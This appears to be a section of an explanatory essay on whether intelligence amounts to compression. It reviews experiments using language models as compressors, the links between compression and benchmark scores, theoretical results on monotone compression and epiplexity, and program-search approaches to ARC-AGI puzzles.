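In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested how far patterns learned from text carry over to images and sound. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights trained on websites, books and code. They cut three 1 GB datasets (enwik9, grayscale patches of photographs, and recordings of people reading aloud) into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The weights stayed fixed, so Chinchilla could adapt to pictures or sound only by using the earlier bytes of the same piece. They then used its predictions to compress the data with arithmetic coding. The table gives the compressed sizes as percentages of the original.

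| Data | LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | Specialized format | Chinchilla, weights not counted | Chinchilla, weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 23.0% | none | 8.3% | 14,008% |
| Images | 57.9% | 58.5% (PNG) | 48.0% | 14,048% |
| Speech | 29.9% | 30.3% (FLAC) | 21.0% | 14,021% |

The paper's abstract gives smaller sizes for Chinchilla, 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech, but Chinchilla beats the standard formats on either set of figures. The last column is so large because Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 GB.

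The Wikipedia result is hard to interpret because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Images and speech are better evidence of general skill, although a few of the images and recordings may have been in the training data, encoded as text. Larger Chinchilla models compressed the images further, with 1 billion, 7 billion and 70 billion weights reducing them to 62.2, 54.7 and 48.0 percent of their original size. A Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, made the images more than twice as large. Learning to predict text is therefore not enough for general compression. The small model differed from Chinchilla in both size and variety of training data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

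Delétang and colleagues also turned the compressor gzip into a predictor and used it to complete half-finished images. The results were much noisier than Chinchilla's. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) formalizes the equivalence between prediction and compression for a restricted class of compressors.

Greene reduced the problem of memorized text by testing Qwen3 models on documents published a year after their release. The standard compressor zstd compressed a megabyte of 2026 news articles to 2.47 bits per byte. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights compressed them to 0.80, and the one with 14 billion to 0.60. The larger model compressed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI to 0.56 bits per byte, but compressed James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, an old book in an invented language, only to 1.87.

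Counting the weights as part of the compressed size reverses the ranking here too. At one byte per weight, the smallest model and the compressed news articles together take 4,801 bits per byte of text, against 8 for the uncompressed text. This total would fall below zstd's only after about 2.88 GB of similar articles. By the same arithmetic, the 14-billion-weight model would need some 530 GB to reach a smaller total than the smallest model.

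### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, examined whether models that compress better also score better on tests. They tested 30 public models on 12 benchmarks in three areas: knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of recent text from web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode it.

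Across the general-purpose models, the correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.94, where −1 would put every model exactly on a straight line. Scores typically fell within about 3 points of the line. The correlation within each area was about −0.95, though the mathematics figure leaves out three Qwen models that scored above the line and showed signs of having trained on benchmark questions.

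The relation was much weaker when the text did not match the test, for example when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. This fits Sutskever's argument that compressing X helps with Y only through what they share. It also means no single compression score can measure general ability.

Huang and colleagues call the linear relation a "universal principle", which goes beyond their evidence. All 30 models are Transformers that learned to predict the next token, largely from similar sources. More computing power and better data would improve both compression and test scores, even if neither caused the other. The correlation also doesn't show how a different kind of program, such as a context-mixing compressor, would score at the same number of bits per character.

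The linear relationship did not hold for newer coding models. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier setup in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear relation. Some models lost points for badly formatted answers, and others had seen instruction data during pretraining. The researchers therefore gave every model the same brief extra training, on 4,995 examples, and tested a wider range of languages and tasks. Bits per character then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score.

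On this curve, saving a given number of bits always multiplies the score by the same factor, so a small improvement in compression raises a strong model's score by more than a weak one's. This can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100 percent. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing both curves on their data, and the fit was worse for individual tasks and for the database language SQL. The link between compression and coding ability held up, but its exact shape seems to depend on the models and tests.

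Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Huang and colleagues excluded these because they no longer predict arbitrary text well. A fairer test would compare how well the original model compresses text with the finished assistant's scores. They cite only one earlier result of this kind, and it covers only mathematical reasoning in LLaMA models.

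The evidence from other languages is less favorable. *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms* (Haddadi and Teahan, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on eight widely spoken languages, and traditional compressors beat it by a wide margin. Relative to the best of them, it did more than three times worse on non-English text than on English. By contrast, Greene's smallest model needed only a third as many bits as zstd for English news. Part of the gap between these results may come from how the two experiments turned predictions into files, since Llama predicted some datasets more accurately than others but compressed them less well. Haddadi and Teahan tested only one model, so they could not check whether better compression goes with better scores in each language.

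Qin and Zhang extended code length to agents, which combine a model with tools and other software, in *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026). They counted the bits that must be sent for the whole system to reconstruct a target. In chess, for example, a program that encodes the rules can exclude illegal moves, and if 30 legal moves remain, 5 bits are enough to identify one. Adding such components shortened the code in five small experiments, on reversed text, chess, proteins, question answering and stories. The count excludes the size of the model and tools, so it measures how much a component helps with one task. Qin and Zhang did not test whether agents with shorter codes also complete more real work.

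## The case that compression is not enough

In the experiments with language models, researchers used arithmetic coding to turn a predictor's probabilities into a compressed file. The claim that intelligence is compression also requires the reverse, that anyone can turn a good compressor into a good predictor. This is always possible with unlimited computing time, but with realistic limits, some excellent compressors are probably useless for prediction.

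### From compressor to predictor

In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Noam Mazor, Andrew Morgan and Rafael Pass worked out which compressors yield good predictors. They consider only efficient programs, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the message's length. A compressor is monotone if its compressed files sort in the same dictionary order as the original messages. They prove that any efficient next-token predictor can be turned into a monotone compressor whose files are at most two bits longer than the predictor's code length. They also prove that any efficient monotone compressor can be turned into a predictor whose code length is no longer than the compressor's files.

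Arithmetic coding does the first conversion. It is monotone because it lays out its intervals in alphabetical order.

For the second, one can feed random bits to the decompressor. A message that compresses to a 20-bit file comes out with probability at least 2^−20, so its code length is at most 20 bits. But this gives probabilities only for whole messages. To predict the next token, one has to add up the probabilities of all messages that begin with the text so far, and there may be too many to list.

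Monotonicity makes the listing unnecessary. Messages with the same beginning are next to each other in dictionary order, so the random strings that decode to them form one unbroken block. A search that halves the range at each step finds each end of the block in about 1,000 steps for 1,000-bit strings. The size of the block gives the probability of that beginning. In the earlier example of arithmetic coding, four of the eight possible three-bit openings (000 to 011) lead to messages that begin with A, and one of those four (010) leads to messages that begin with AB, so the probability of B after A is 1/4.

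If one-way functions exist, a compressor that scrambles the order can compress perfectly and still not help with prediction. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator from any such function. The generator stretches a random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. For example, a generator might turn 1,000-bit seeds into 2,000-bit strings. Mazor, Morgan and Pass construct each message by taking the 2,000-bit string and adding its seed to the end.

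A compressor can discard the first 2,000 bits and keep the seed, because the decompressor can run the generator again. The compressed file is 1,000 bits long, and no method does better on average. A predictor that reads from left to right reaches the 2,000 bits before the seed. Those bits look random, so it needs about 2,000 bits to encode them, and up to 1,000 more for the seed, which it can't work out from the string.

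The proof is by contradiction. A predictor that did much better on the first part would give the generator's strings noticeably higher probabilities than it gives to coin flips. Anyone could then use those probabilities to tell the two apart, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. The problem disappears if the seed comes first, because the predictor can encode the seed in 1,000 bits and then compute the rest.

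Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although modern cryptography depends on them. If even a slightly weaker kind does not exist, every efficient compressor yields a predictor that is about as good.

The theorem also helps explain the noisy images Delétang and colleagues got when they used gzip as a predictor. They estimated each possible next symbol's probability from how much it lengthened the compressed file. Lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between two probabilities is always a power of two. If a source outputs 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the best available ratio is 2 to 1. Using that ratio wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million symbols. Mazor, Morgan and Pass avoid this loss by working with the probabilities of complete messages.

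This weakens arguments that start from K, because a short program for some data may give nobody a practical way to predict it. Ordinary text contains little data of this kind. A web page may print a file's checksum, a short code computed from the file, before the file itself, but a predictor needs only a few hundred extra bits to encode that page. None of this counts against language models, which are already predictors.

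### Structure and noise

Two-part descriptions separate the structure in data from the noise, but they don't limit how long the model can run. A pseudorandom string therefore counts as simple, because a short program can generate it, even though every real observer sees only noise.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit. Consider all programs that can compute probabilities for the data X within T steps, and let P be the one that minimizes

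|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the epiplexity of X is |P| for this best program. The second term, the expected code length of the data, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with T steps. The minimum description length principle minimizes the same sum, but here each term has its own meaning, and both depend on the observer's computing power. Finzi and colleagues proved that pseudorandom strings have close to maximum time-bounded entropy and close to zero epiplexity.

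In practice, epiplexity is estimated from a network's training run as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the model that averaged 2.6 bits per token over 1.4 trillion tokens ends at 2.4, the estimate is 0.2 × 1.4 trillion = 280 billion bits, or 35 GB. The estimate is rough because neither of the two code lengths is the shortest possible, and their difference need not be an upper or lower bound on epiplexity. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first. It usually gives values several times smaller but ranks datasets in much the same order.

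The purpose of the new measure is to resolve three apparent paradoxes, in which classical theory conflicts with experience.

The first is that computation cannot create information. K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant, so processing data by a simple rule adds almost nothing. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from little more than the rules. To study this, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to their own state and that of their two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to state any of them. The researchers trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps:

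- Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict almost perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes the three cases, because a program with enough time can simply run the rule.

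The second paradox concerns order. Kolmogorov's addition rule implies that describing x and then y takes about as many bits as describing y and then x. But language models predict English better forward than backward, and the generator's string is predictable only if the seed comes first. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles equally well, but the position-first models judged which side was ahead much more accurately.

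The third is that a model trained to match its data should learn nothing beyond the process that produced them. Sutskever's example of a murder mystery suggests otherwise. To predict the murderer's name, a reader has to solve the case, whereas the author could choose the murderer first and write the clues afterward. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version, in which a program generates a sequence of 512 symbols from a table of probabilities for eight symbols, and the network sees the table with some parts missing. The network learned to use the parts it could see and to infer the others from the sequence, although the generating program does no inference. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

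Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small pictures, using models of up to 160 million weights and the same amount of computation for each. The pictures contained the most total information, but more than 99 percent of it was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Text had the highest epiplexity and pictures the lowest. This may explain why training on text helps with so many other tasks.

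Total description length is therefore a poor measure of how much a dataset can teach. It is still a fair way to compare two models on the same data, because the unpredictable part of the data adds the same length to both totals. Finzi and colleagues make the same distinction, offering epiplexity as a way to choose data and leaving the choice of models to minimum description length.

One limit of epiplexity is that it measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task. Another is that it can fall as understanding improves. With enough computing power, a network can simulate rule 54 step by step, and its epiplexity then drops sharply because it no longer needs a large stock of approximate patterns.

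### Efficiency and purpose

François Chollet, a computer scientist who designed a well-known series of reasoning tests, proposed a rival definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing to the new tasks. By this definition, a chess program that learned from a million games is less intelligent than one that plays equally well after a hundred.

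Each puzzle in his test, ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says that brute-force search demonstrates skill but not intelligence. Its *Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against the cost per task.

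Counting the full description length already covers much of Chollet's objection. Online coding penalizes slow learning, and counting the length of the compressor's own program penalizes built-in knowledge. The part not covered is the difficulty of generalizing, which Chollet defines, using algorithmic complexity, as the share of the best solution to the new situations that the shortest solution to the training situations does not supply.

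Suppose a delivery robot has driven only on dry roads. The shortest program that drives well on them contains nothing about ice, and compressing the robot's driving records further will not add anything about it. Solomonoff's predictor is less exposed to this problem because it keeps longer programs that also fit the records, with less weight. But it needs some evidence of ice before those programs gain influence, and the robot's first mistake on ice may destroy it.

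Sutskever has raised a similar concern about real models. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they generalize dramatically worse than people and called this a fundamental problem. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours but has a less successful career than a student who did well after only 100. His remarks suggest that trained networks are still far from the ideal compressor. They are consistent with his 2023 argument, whose guarantee applies only to that ideal.

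Part of the gap has since narrowed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a system into small games without explaining the rules or the goal, and scores it by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number first-time human players take. The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent. These scores measure how efficiently a model learns within a game, but do not count the text it trained on beforehand, which is far more than any person reads.

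Another objection is that compression does not determine which data to compress. A camera pointed at a tree records mostly the flutter of leaves, and a system that tried to shorten the recordings could spend all its effort modeling their movement.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress answers part of this. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2009), he proposed rewarding an agent for the number of bits that learning saves on its past observations. If a record took 1,000 bits before the agent improved its compressor and takes 700 afterward, the reward is 300. Random flutter takes 1,000 bits before and after, so the reward is zero. A blank wall also gives no reward, because the agent can already describe it in a few bits. The reward leads the agent toward things it can learn but has not learned yet.

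Compression progress does not lead an agent toward anything useful, since the agent can make as much progress on an elaborate wallpaper pattern as on a tool. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, needs more than compression by design, because its purpose comes from the reward that its planner maximizes. The remaining disagreement between Hutter and his critics is about how much of the difficulty of intelligence lies in prediction.

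### Searching for short programs

Training a language model is at most an indirect search for short programs. Asking a model to write them is more direct. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models a sequence of bytes and asked for the shortest program that prints it. The natural sequences were 128 bytes long and came from Wikipedia, human DNA and speech recordings. The others came from a generator of artificial patterns. The table shows how often the programs were correct. The numbers in brackets are the average size of the correct programs relative to the same data compressed with gzip, so a value below 1 beats gzip.

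| Data | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o | SeqCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6.5% (3.17) | 54.2% (1.94) | 0% |
| DNA | 24.8% (2.06) | 50.3% (1.73) | 0% |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0% (1.66) | 36.4% (1.43) | 0.1% |
| Artificial patterns | 33.3% (2.18) | 44.7% (1.65) | 92.5% (0.56) |

Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder on a million artificial sequences, each paired with a program that generates it. It became good at finding patterns in such sequences, but not in natural data. The other two models rarely compressed natural data even when their programs were correct. The researchers read a sample of those programs and found that more than 95 percent simply contained the sequence in some form.

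Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The design also limits what any model could achieve on text. A language model can compress a sentence using the patterns of English it learned in training, but the program has to print the sentence without them. Even the shortest program may therefore save very little space on 128 bytes of prose.

CompressARC, the system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, applies the idea to Chollet's puzzles. It is a network with 76,000 weights, trained from scratch on each puzzle alone. The network turns random numbers into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training minimizes the bits needed to specify suitable random numbers plus the bits needed to correct the network's versions of the known grids. This total excludes corrections to the missing grid, so the network fills it in with whatever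 follows from its description of the others. After 2,000 training steps per puzzle, which took about 20 minutes, CompressARC solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test.

A standard image network that also trained only on the puzzle it was solving solved 0.75 percent of the puzzles. But the two networks differ in design as well as in what they minimize, and CompressARC has built-in operations suited to the puzzles, such as shifting a picture by one pixel. The total CompressARC minimizes also leaves out the network's weights, which would take 76,000 bits even at one bit each. Eight 10-by-10 grids in ten colors take about 2,700 bits uncompressed. CompressARC is therefore good evidence that a system can solve some puzzles without pretraining, but weaker evidence that it solves them by finding the shortest program.

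*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small network, which Vakde trained from scratch on many puzzles at once. It scored more than twice as high as CompressARC, but solved only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 version. An earlier post in the same series, *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*, predicts that compressing more of the available puzzle data will raise scores further.

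Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that uses evolutionary search to find the programs that best compress a puzzle. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search, based on concepts that nearly all people share, such as counting and movement. AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, more than either method alone.

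Systems built on large pretrained models now score far higher. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 test, up from a winning score of 24.03 percent a year earlier (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top system, which scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. In it, several copies of a language model with 176 billion weights write programs to transform the grids, test those programs and revise the results.

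Writing programs also made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games without this system and 95.35 percent with it, although the second score is based on the better of two attempts for games that went badly at first. GPT-6 Astra does something similar by itself. Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that Astra builds a compact symbolic model of each game, and says in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the key open question is how robust this ability is.

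These results are clearer evidence for searching for programs than for keeping them short. The agents test their programs against examples or past moves, and a long program can pass such a test as easily as a short one. Unlike CompressARC and AlexNot, the agents also start with a pretrained model that can suggest plausible rules. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.
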